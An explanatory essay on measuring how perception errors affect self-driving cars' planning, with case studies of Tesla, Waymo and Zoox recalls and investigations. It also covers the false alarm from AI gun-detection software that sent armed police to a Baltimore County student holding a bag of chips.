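Ordinary detection scores count a missed parked car 50 metres away as heavily as a missed car directly ahead. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, weighted errors by their effect on the car's plan instead. They trained a neural network to predict where a human driver would go, given a map and the positions of surrounding objects. They then ran this planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compared the results. Their measure, planning KL-divergence, is

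PKL = sum over future moments of KL(P, Q)

where P gives the probability of each possible position of the car when the planner receives the true objects, and Q gives the same when it receives the detected ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far Q departs from P:

KL(P, Q) = sum over positions of P × ln(P ÷ Q)

Suppose the planner assigns a 90 percent probability to going straight on and 10 percent to moving left. A phantom car in the lane ahead changes these to 20 and 80 percent. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.8), or about 1.15. A phantom car in a car park that leaves the probabilities at 90 and 10 percent gives a divergence of zero.

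The real planner used squares 30 centimetres wide and planned about four seconds ahead. Philion and colleagues trained it on 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. When they chose scenes in which PKL and standard scores ranked the severity of errors differently, people agreed with PKL's ranking 79 percent of the time. This shows that PKL matches people's intuitions about danger, but nobody checked those intuitions against crashes.

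In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) applied PKL to every entry in a nuScenes detection contest. Rankings by PKL and by mean average precision were very similar overall, with a correlation of 0.93, but the correlation was only 0.47 among the most accurate detectors. A manufacturer choosing between good detectors could therefore pick a different one depending on which score it used.

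The study also measured how the confidence threshold for cars affected the plan. The table gives the median PKL (lower is better) for three detectors.

| Threshold for cars | MEGVII | MonoDIS | Noah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 | 4.23 | 2.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 1.78 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 2.05 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 5.73 | 3.60 |

For all three detectors, a threshold of 0.9, which hides many real cars, disturbed the plan more than a threshold of zero, which lets through every false alarm. The best threshold also differed between detectors, so one that works for a detector may not work for its replacement.

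At night, the detectors became less accurate but their PKL improved. MEGVII's mean average precision fell from 0.53 to 0.37, while its PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30. Guo and colleagues suggest that quieter roads make planning easier. But they used the median to limit the influence of extreme cases, and missing a single pedestrian on an empty road at night is an extreme case, so a good median could hide fatal errors.

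### When the plan stays the same

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that how much a car's path changes is a poor measure of harm. A car that makes a long detour around a phantom traffic cone loses only a little time. A car that moves slightly to one side because of an error and hits a real cone changes its path much less but does more damage. The path can also stay the same even though the planner sees a different situation, as when two phantom cones leave just enough room for the car to pass between them.

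They propose instead to measure how an error changes the planner's comparison of its options. In their example, a car two metres wide is driving along the middle of a road, and a cone stands two to three metres to the left of the centre line. The perception software places the cone zero to one metre to the left, in the car's way. The planner gives hitting a cone a penalty of 10 and braking hard a penalty of 5. With the cone in its true position, driving on has no penalty, so it scores 5 better than braking. The error raises the penalty for driving on to 10, which is 5 worse than braking, so the car brakes unnecessarily.

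If the software had given a 40 percent probability that the cone was in the way, driving on would have had an expected cost of 4, so the car would still have driven on. But the advantage of driving on over braking would have shrunk from 5 to 1, and a slightly larger error would have changed the plan. A test that compared only the chosen paths would record no effect.

Li and Yang split every error into a planning-critical part, which changes this comparison, and a planning-invariant part, which doesn't. In the cone example, the planning-critical part makes up a third of the error's squared size.

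The objection is stronger against comparing single paths than against PKL, which compares probabilities and may detect when a plan has become less certain. Li and Yang's method also needs a planner that assigns explicit costs, whereas PKL can use one that only imitates human drivers. But their main point holds against both PKL and simpler comparisons, because the size of a change in path doesn't show whether the new path hits anything.

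The same reasoning shows which uncertainty a planner needs to know about. If braking would prevent a collision, it is worth braking when

probability of collision > cost of braking ÷ cost of collision

With the penalties in the example, the car should brake only if the probability that the object is a person exceeds 50 percent. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking, that threshold drops to 0.1 percent. The car should therefore slow down for an object that is probably a post but has a 5 percent chance of being a pedestrian about to step out. A planner that receives only the label "post" can't respond to that risk.

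Uncertainty about an object's category may not matter by itself. In Tempe, the car should have braked for a bicycle, a pedestrian or an unknown object crossing its path. The important uncertainty was whether the object would cross or continue along its own lane. The repeated changes of category were a sign that the prediction was unreliable, but the software treated each new category as certain.

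A planner that braked hard at every 0.1 percent risk would make the car unusable, and other drivers might run into it. But a planner can also brake gently. When the Tempe system first changed the woman's category, 5.2 seconds before impact, steady braking of 2.0 m/s² would have been enough to stop. Slowing gently at that point would have caused little disruption if the object had turned out to be harmless. The calculation depends on the probabilities being roughly right, which they may not be in unfamiliar scenes.

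### Scoring errors by braking and lost speed

Two research groups using planner-based measures may rate the same error differently if their planners differ. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) uses equations of motion instead and scores false alarms and misses separately.

For a false alarm, they calculate the braking that the phantom would call for in each image:

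braking = (v − u)² ÷ (2 × (R − (v − u) × t))

where v is the car's speed, u the phantom's speed, R the distance between them and t a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. False Speed Reduction is the average of this braking multiplied by the time that the phantom lasts. A stationary phantom 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 8 metres per second calls for 1.4 m/s². If that demand lasts two seconds, the score is 2.8 metres per second, or about 10 km/h of speed lost for nothing.

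A miss is scored by the Maximum Deceleration Rate, the hardest braking that the missed object would have required at any moment. An emergency therefore counts fully even if it is brief, while a false alarm counts for more the longer it lasts. A third measure gives the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear.

Kaul and colleagues tested three recognition systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another collection of recorded drives. They treated a miss as critical at 4 m/s² or more and a false alarm as critical at 2.5 m/s or more. They report that 65 to 93 percent of errors fell below these thresholds. Some of their detailed counts give higher shares. On Argoverse 2, for example, only 312 of one system's 56,614 false alarms for cars were critical.

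The table gives the results for cars on nuScenes, with each score added up over all errors.

| System | False alarms | Total speed lost (m/s) | Missed cars | Total peak braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 | 3,252 | 7,550 |
| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 | 3,554 | 8,247 |
| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 | 3,865 | 9,766 |

AB3DMOT had fewer false alarms than CenterPoint, but they reduced speed more in total. On Argoverse 2, the order reversed, and CenterPoint's false alarms reduced speed more than twice as much as AB3DMOT's. BEVFusion, the only one of the three to use cameras as well as lidar, had by far the fewest false alarms and the most missed cars. All three systems used a confidence threshold of 0.1, which doesn't mean the same thing for detectors with different calibration.

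The scores are not literal predictions of what a car would do. The largest False Speed Reduction in the study was 200 metres per second (720 km/h), which is more speed than any car could lose. This happens because the method uses recorded drives, in which the car never slows down for the phantom, so the method calculates that it needs to brake again in every image.

The count of critical misses is also too high, because the method first checks whether two vehicles could possibly collide without considering lanes or road edges. About 90 percent of the critical misses for cars on nuScenes were not in the car's path, and many of the missed vehicles were more than 20 metres to one side. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to find errors worth examining, not to certify that a car is safe. The scores could also leave out a case like Tempe, because a test that matches detections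 to real objects by position alone would count the woman as detected throughout.

### The same failure at different speeds and places

The same recognition error may be harmless on an empty road but cause a crash at a busy intersection. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, account for this in a model of a whole drive. The simulated car is always in one of eight states, depending on whether it is at an intersection, whether it is driving fast or slowly, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. It moves between these states at rates taken from recordings of human drivers.

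When a hazard appears, the car detects it in time, detects it late or overlooks it. An overlooked hazard doesn't always cause a crash, because the car in front may speed up again, and a crash can still happen after the car detects a hazard, for example if another driver cuts in too closely. In the model, the car overlooks a hazard for an average of 0.8 seconds on a fast stretch between intersections, and 2.9 seconds at an intersection at low speed, before it crashes or detects the hazard late.

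The setting of a recognition error matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a car overlooks one hazard in a million everywhere. On open road it meets 10 hazards an hour, and 30 percent of overlooked ones end in a crash. At intersections it meets 40 an hour, and 10 percent of overlooked ones end in a crash. That gives 3 crashes per million hours on open road and 4 at intersections. But if the car drives fast on open road and slowly at intersections, most of the serious crashes will happen on open road, so an engineer who wanted to prevent injuries would work on the open-road failures first. For comparison, Popov and colleagues say that matching an average human driver in Germany would require an accident rate below 10 per million hours.

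The model classes a crash as serious above 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and minor below that. This threshold is for collisions between cars, but a pedestrian can easily die at a lower speed. Using the model for city streets would require a lower threshold for crashes with pedestrians, and the "slow" failures would then matter much more.

### Driving without a list of objects

All these tools depend on the software producing a list of objects and then planning a path from it. An end-to-end driving model instead learns to go directly from sensor data to a path or to steering and braking commands. It has no step where changing an object's label can erase its history, and it can use details that a list of boxes would leave out, such as where a pedestrian is looking.

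It also makes errors harder to trace. If the car fails to slow down for a pedestrian, engineers may be unable to tell whether the model failed to recognise her or recognised her and chose the wrong speed. They can have the model list the objects it detects, but the path it plans doesn't necessarily depend on that list. Li and Yang also warn that models trained to imitate human drivers can do badly in conditions unlike their training, and that learning from recordings doesn't teach them how their own actions affect other traffic over time. Philion and colleagues cite a study in which an explicit recognition step improved driving, but the study dates from 2020 or earlier and its findings may not apply to newer models.

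Engineers can still test an end-to-end model by adding a pedestrian with a bicycle to a recorded scene and comparing the model's plans with and without her. They can note how far away she is when the planned speed first drops. That distance must be long enough for the car to brake. At 72 km/h, a car with Uber's original braking limits would have to respond at least 42 metres away, while one that could brake at 9 m/s² immediately would need at least 22 metres.

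## Recognition failures in vehicles on the road

Uber's car in Tempe was a prototype, but Tesla now sells driving software to ordinary car owners, and Waymo and Zoox run robotaxis, taxis with nobody at the wheel. Much of what the public knows about these vehicles' mistakes comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States and can press a manufacturer for a recall. A software recall usually means an update to every affected car, so the number of cars recalled doesn't show how many went wrong. Digital Trends explains in *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) that a high completion rate shows the manufacturer delivered the fix but doesn't show whether it worked.

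A car's software may fail to detect an obstacle, put it in the wrong category, or recognise it and then do the wrong thing. The repair depends on which of these happened, and could be a better sensor, more training images or a new driving rule. Public filings often don't contain enough detail to tell which failure occurred.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. When it made this change, Tesla added a "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver.

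NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, usually the last step before it closes a case or seeks a recall. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

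In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that were impairing the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA learned of more such crashes from Tesla's answers and found that in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Nothing in the findings suggests that FSD mistook a car for something else.

A late warning is almost useless at high speed. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 97 metres to stop. The car would cover that distance in 3.5 seconds without braking, so the driver needs at least that much warning to avoid hitting an obstacle. If the warning comes only one second ahead, the car hits the obstacle before the driver starts to brake.

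Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the warning system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and was concerned that the updated version also failed to give proper warnings.

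Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the problem with glare. The name suggests that the network works from the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed image, which could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards. But it can't recover detail from sensor cells that the sun has filled to their limit, and it can only partly help in fog, which lowers contrast before the light reaches the lens.

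Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended removing radar. He argued that cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than information, and that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. The first argument has some merit, because a car that brakes at every stray radar echo will have more false alarms. The second is weak in an investigation into driving in low visibility, since people also crash in fog. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Musk conceded in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time.

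In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek expects it to contain evidence that radar catches things cameras miss, but the title alone doesn't establish that. NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Another request, about the choice of threshold, covers any changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes increased misses.

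NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions were beyond what FSD could handle, or that they had to step in. It asked Tesla to account for public statements such as "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions".

Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would require knowing how far FSD has driven in fog and glare. Nine is also probably an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency is examining six more incidents.

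Tesla had until 12 August to reply. On 13 October, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. They have not confirmed that FSD was active, so the crash is not yet evidence about what the software can recognise. After the crash, Digital Trends still described the analysis as under way, and its timeline of Tesla investigations shows no recall resulting from the analysis.

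### Smoke and flood water

Zoox, which Amazon owns, recalled its robotaxi software in July 2026 because smoke might confuse the vehicles, as Campbell reports in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* (2026). "Confused" could describe at least two errors. Smoke can hide a fire engine from a camera, which is a miss. It can also reflect a lidar's laser light and look like a solid object, which is a false alarm that could leave the car standing in the road. Either error could put a robotaxi in the way of firefighters, and it is unclear from the wording which one Zoox meant to fix.

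On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, at roughly 40 mph (64 km/h), according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics, adds that the software had identified that the water might be too deep, and that the car slowed down but did not stop. If that is right, the car recognised the hazard but responded to it wrongly.

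The software may still have lacked the most important information, which was the depth of the water. Muddy water hides the road beneath it, so 10 centimetres of water can look much the same as a metre. People misjudge floods for the same reason. But a planner that accounts for uncertainty about the depth can stop the car and choose another route, and a robotaxi with no passengers loses very little by doing so.

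Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles. Its first measures were tighter weather restrictions, updated maps and interim software changes. The restrictions and maps keep cars away from floods but don't improve their ability to assess water. Waymo suspended service in six cities later in May, after videos showed two of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta.

The Dallas Observer also describes a video that appears to show a Waymo running a red light in Dallas. The company said the light "was heavily dimmed". If so, this was a simpler failure to see, caused by low contrast between the lamp and its housing. A person could also miss the lamp, but a driver who notices that a traffic light looks dark has a reason to slow down.

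### Closed freeway lanes

HeadTopics counted at least 13 cases of Waymo cars driving into closed freeway work zones over five weeks in April and May 2026. In the first case, in Phoenix, a car drove past a ramp closure sign. Elliot Slade, a passenger in the San Francisco area, told CBS News that his car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). In a post quoted by SFist, he wrote that the car went through cones and swerved around huge trucks (*Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, 2026).

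If the car swerved around the trucks, it had detected them. It may have missed the cones, or it may have detected each one without recognizing that together they closed the lane. Older networks made a similar mistake on a smaller scale when they used an animal's contours but not how those contours were arranged. A detector may have categories for "cone" and "sign" but none for "closed road", because a closure is not a single object. Sometimes it is only a police car parked across a ramp.

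Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June. CBS News describes the fault as a failure to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. The company began resuming freeway rides at the end of July with updates that included "advanced scene recognition" and routing changes, which suggests it thought recognition was at least part of the problem.

The problem recurred on November 5, when three Waymos entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers drive ahead of the traffic to slow every lane. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that a video shows an officer swerving in front of the robotaxi to slow it. The software had presumably detected the patrol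 cars, since it tried to go around them, but it is unknown whether it classified them as police or as ordinary slow traffic.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Waymo then suspended its freeway rides in other states too, but continued testing on freeways with people at the wheel. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can both detect work zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them. This condition applies whether the cars failed to detect these hazards or detected them but responded wrongly.

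About a week later, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, and one for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. The recalls cover 3,871 vehicles, according to one report cited in The Machine Record, an incident register that draws on press reports. Waymo had already updated its software for the intersection problem but was still developing a remedy for the freeway problem. The ban remained in force after the recalls, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026).

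### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm swings out, because children may be about to cross. In 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus that was letting students off. It passed the front arm that guides children as they cross, then the stop arm on the other side of the bus. NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation that October. It noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

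The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses between the start of that school year and early December. In one, a student was still in the road, according to The Robot Report. Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November 2025 and believed that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do. But according to Axios's *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the district reported five more cases that month, after Waymo had told it about software updates.

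Waymo filed the formal recall in December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its arm was still out. The cars had detected the bus, so the defect looks like a wrong response to a correctly recognised object. A recognition error is still possible, because flashing lamps appear dark in some camera images, and software that gives those images too much weight could wrongly classify the bus as having finished loading.

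HeadTopics reports that in January 2026 a Waymo stopped behind a school bus, then drove on after a remote human worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

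These two statements can both be true, and neither shows how well the update worked. If the incidents covered three school months before the update and nine after it, with the same amount of driving near buses each month, an update that halved the rate would still leave 60 percent of the incidents in the later period. The agency's total would help, but it isn't public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo's figure is also hard to interpret, because the months since March include the summer holidays and a citation requires a camera or an officer to catch the car. The later incidents do show that the update did not eliminate the problem.

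NHTSA is separately investigating a January 2026 crash near a school in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo hit a child who was probably hidden. According to NHTSA (2026), she had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. No camera could have recognised her while the SUV blocked the view, so the main question is whether the car was going too fast for a street where children might appear. HeadTopics reported the car's speed as about 17 mph (27 km/h). A car that starts braking at 7 m/s² after a fifth of a second needs nearly 6 metres to stop from that speed, but just over 2 metres from 10 mph (16 km/h).

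### Crash rates of robotaxis and people

These cases don't show whether robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers overall. Waymo claims that they are much safer, with 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injury. The figures cover its "rider-only" miles, driven with nobody at the wheel. Potter, who reports the figures, doesn't give the number of miles or say which human drivers they were compared with, and both affect what the percentages mean.

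The average crash rate for all American drivers includes icy rural roads, old cars and long motorway journeys, while Waymo's cars have driven mostly on city streets. A fair comparison would use people driving similar cars on the same streets. It would also have to count the same kinds of crashes, since people often don't report minor bumps to the police, while robotaxi companies have to report many of theirs to regulators.

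The number of miles matters most for rare outcomes. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025. At two million a week, it would have reached about 240 million by November 2026, and probably more because its fleet grew. That is enough to compare its injury crashes well with those of human drivers, but not its deaths. If human drivers cause 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American average, they would cause about three over 240 million miles, and a fleet exactly as dangerous would still have a 5 or 6 percent chance of causing none.

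The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports, from the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. Its crashes in Los Angeles still tripled in a year because it put more cars on the road. California recorded 572 crashes involving automated vehicles in 2026 up to 19 November, and Waymo's cars were in 536 of them, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). That share mostly reflects the size of Waymo's fleet, and its cars didn't necessarily cause the crashes. Neither source compares Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, so the 82 and 95 percent remain the company's claims. A crash rate for Tesla's FSD would measure the software and the human driver together, because the driver is supposed to correct the software's mistakes.

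Even if Waymo's figures are right, its cars can make mistakes that few people would. The table uses invented numbers for injury crashes over the same distance.

| Cause | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, tiredness, distraction or speeding | 80 | 2 |
| Other mistakes that people often make | 20 | 6 |
| Mistakes that people rarely make | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **18** |

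The robotaxis have 82 percent fewer injury crashes, but more than half of their crashes come from mistakes that people rarely make. Software doesn't get drunk or look at a phone, which prevents far more injuries than the unfamiliar mistakes cause. For a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver, the total number of injuries matters more than how strange the mistakes are.

A regulator also has to consider who bears the risk and where. An average over all of Waymo's miles is a poor measure of the risk to people repairing a freeway at night, because the cars spend a tiny share of their time near them. If the 13 entries into work zones occurred over ten million miles, or five weeks' driving at the 2025 pace, the rate would be one per 770,000 miles, a distance that an American who drives 13,000 miles a year would take 59 years to cover. But most of those miles were nowhere near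 a closed lane. It would be more useful to compare the share of closures that the cars drove into with the same share for human drivers. The same applies to school buses.

Errors in a fleet can also be less independent than errors among people. Two people looking at the same pictures often make mistakes on different ones, but robotaxis running the same software in the same conditions will tend to fail together. Three Waymos entered the Burlingame closure, for example. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos stalled at dark traffic lights and blocked streets, and HeadTopics reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 of them. An update can correct a mistake across the whole fleet, though the school-bus and work-zone cases show that updates don't always work.

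Crash rates also leave out dangerous mistakes that happen to hurt nobody. Waymo says the recent work-zone incidents on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries, so they add nothing to its crash rate. But if one entry into a work zone in every 100 injured a worker, the 13 entries in spring and the three in November would still have had an 85 percent chance of injuring nobody.

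## When a person must check the machine's alert

A self-driving car usually has to act on what its software recognises before anyone can check it. There is a little more time to check a school camera's report of a gun, and companies that sell gun-detection software rely on a person to check each alert before police respond. That person's job is difficult because nearly all alerts about rare events are false.

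### Why most alerts are false

The share of alerts that are true depends on three numbers:

share true = (b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, or how often the target is present. The detector reports a share h of the real cases and raises a false alarm for a share f of the harmless ones.

Suppose a school system uses software to check short video clips for guns, and one clip in 10 million shows a gun. The software detects 90 percent of guns and raises one false alarm per 10,000 harmless clips. In 10 million clips, it produces about 1,000 false alarms and an average of 0.9 true alerts. Only about one alert in 1,100 is true, even though the software classifies about 99.99 percent of clips correctly. The table shows how these results change as the software improves.

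| Guns detected | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 clips | 1 in 1,112 |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 clips | 1 in 1,001 |
| 90% | 1 in 100,000 clips | 1 in 112 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 clips | 1 in 12 |

Reducing false alarms changes the result a great deal, much more than catching every gun would. But if the engineer reduces them by raising the threshold, the detector will also miss more guns.

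A human checker helps, though less than one might expect. If the checker cancels 99 percent of the false alarms and mistakenly cancels 5 percent of the alerts for real guns, police would still answer roughly 12 false alarms for each real gun.

Schools that scan pupils at the door have a similar problem. Baltimore's city schools use walk-through scanners made by Evolv, which use electromagnetic sensors instead of cameras. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, about 30 percent of the 14,000 entries each morning trigger alerts, nearly all for things like laptops and drink cans. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, or about 750,000 in a 180-day school year. The schools found no weapons in one school year and a single BB gun in the next.

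A school official took the low numbers as a sign that the scanners deter people from bringing weapons. The numbers would also be low if few pupils had ever carried weapons or if the scanners missed them. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* describes one such miss, in which a pupil in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife through Evolv scanners in 2022 and, according to police, later stabbed a classmate. A false alarm at these doors usually leads to a bag search, but one that reaches armed police can do far more harm.

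### The Kenwood High School alert

Baltimore County's school system, which is separate from the city's, uses software from Omnilert to search the pictures from its existing cameras for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) says that trained staff in a central safety office are supposed to review each alert and validate or cancel it. Under this procedure, the office calls the police only if its staff validate the alert. Principals and other staff receive the same alerts and cancellations, but only to keep them informed.

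On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. The school system gives this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's system issued an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a member of the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
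| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

A person checked the alert in two minutes and got the right answer, but police still arrived 17 minutes later with guns drawn. Body-camera footage described in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* shows officers handcuffing and searching students.

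Omnilert's alert had flagged a possible gun for people to check, and three people had checked and found none. The officers were still told about a person with a weapon. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a second-hand summary of an Ars Technica article, adds that the principal's own message had said the object might not be a weapon. If so, her doubt was lost between the school and the officers. Uber's planner in Tempe had a similar weakness, since it treated each new category as certain.

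### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after complaints about the software. The Banner describes the office's November 2025 report in detail. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. The investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the separate text cancelling the alert. The principal told them she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and hearing from police that they had cleared the grounds.

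Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, ten of them in the police department. With so many recipients, somebody was more likely to act without knowing what the others had decided. The school system told investigators that it had trained administrators in person before switching the software on, but it had no attendance logs to prove it. The inspector general recommended holding training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same form. The inspector general also warned that the school system loses control over an alert once police become involved, according to WMAR-2 News.

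Omnilert said the false alarm occurred because the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers near his hip. Both explanations could be true, because when an object is partly hidden, a detector has little of its outline to use and depends more on the hand and arm around it. An engineer could test the explanations by editing the bag out of the video and rerunning the software. The same kind of test would show whether red light caused the Wyze camera's fire alerts.

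The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software considers objects and movement but not race. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, was not persuaded. The reasoning is incomplete, because a detector can ignore race and still raise more false alarms for one group, for example if dark objects are harder to separate from dark skin in poor light. False-alarm rates for each group would be better evidence. Davis also asked whether the principal would have contacted police about white students. Testing the software can't answer that question, because it concerns the principal's judgement.

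### The 99 percent figure

Staff in Baltimore County had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent required them to contact the police, according to the Banner's account of the inspector general's report. Press reports often make the less careful claim that 99 percent of the alerts were false. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* attributes this claim to the inspector general, and WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit puts the figure at more than 99 percent.

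Those two claims differ slightly. An alert about a toy gun, or about the pistol on a police officer's belt, may need no police response even though the software recognised a gun or something made to look like one. Staff may also have called the police about some alerts that proved false. The figure is therefore a more reliable measure of how rarely an alert led to a justified call than of how often the software misidentified an object, and it doesn't measure how many guns the software missed.

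Software can also make few mistakes per hour of video even when a high share of its alerts are false. Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. The school system counts more than 7,000 cameras and the inspector general 9,500. If Engel's number is right, an average camera raises a false alarm about once every two years. That rate is low for each camera, but the county would still have 12 false alarms a day, and somebody could send the police to a child because of any one of them.

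The alert about Allen carried a 90 percent confidence rating, according to the students' complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. A principal who saw that number could easily take it to mean a 90 percent chance of a gun. Suppose the score was perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the pictures showed guns. Pictures of guns would then get a score of 0.9 nine times as often as harmless pictures would. At a school where one clip in 10 million shows a gun, a clip with that score would have about nine chances in 10 million of showing one.

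### The company's reply and the lawsuit

Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed, according to the Baltimore Sun (2025). Myriam Rogers, the superintendent at the time, also defended the system, saying in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that the software is meant to send an alert when it finds certain characteristics, so that people can look.

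An Omnilert spokesperson also told CBS News that the image sent to the company's personnel closely resembled a gun and was "verified and forwarded within seconds". According to the students' complaint, Omnilert's monitoring team approved the image before it went to the school system. The school system's staff cancelled the alert, so if these accounts are right, two groups of people checked the image and reached opposite conclusions.

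The four students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, its school board, the principal and police officers. The students want damages and an order stopping the schools from using Omnilert until training and procedures improve. No court has ruled on their claims.

The main factual dispute is whether the principal knew about the cancellation. Engel says the principal overrode it. School officials say she did not know about it, and the inspector general's account supports them. The complaint also alleges that she and the school's police officer later joked about the incident in text messages.

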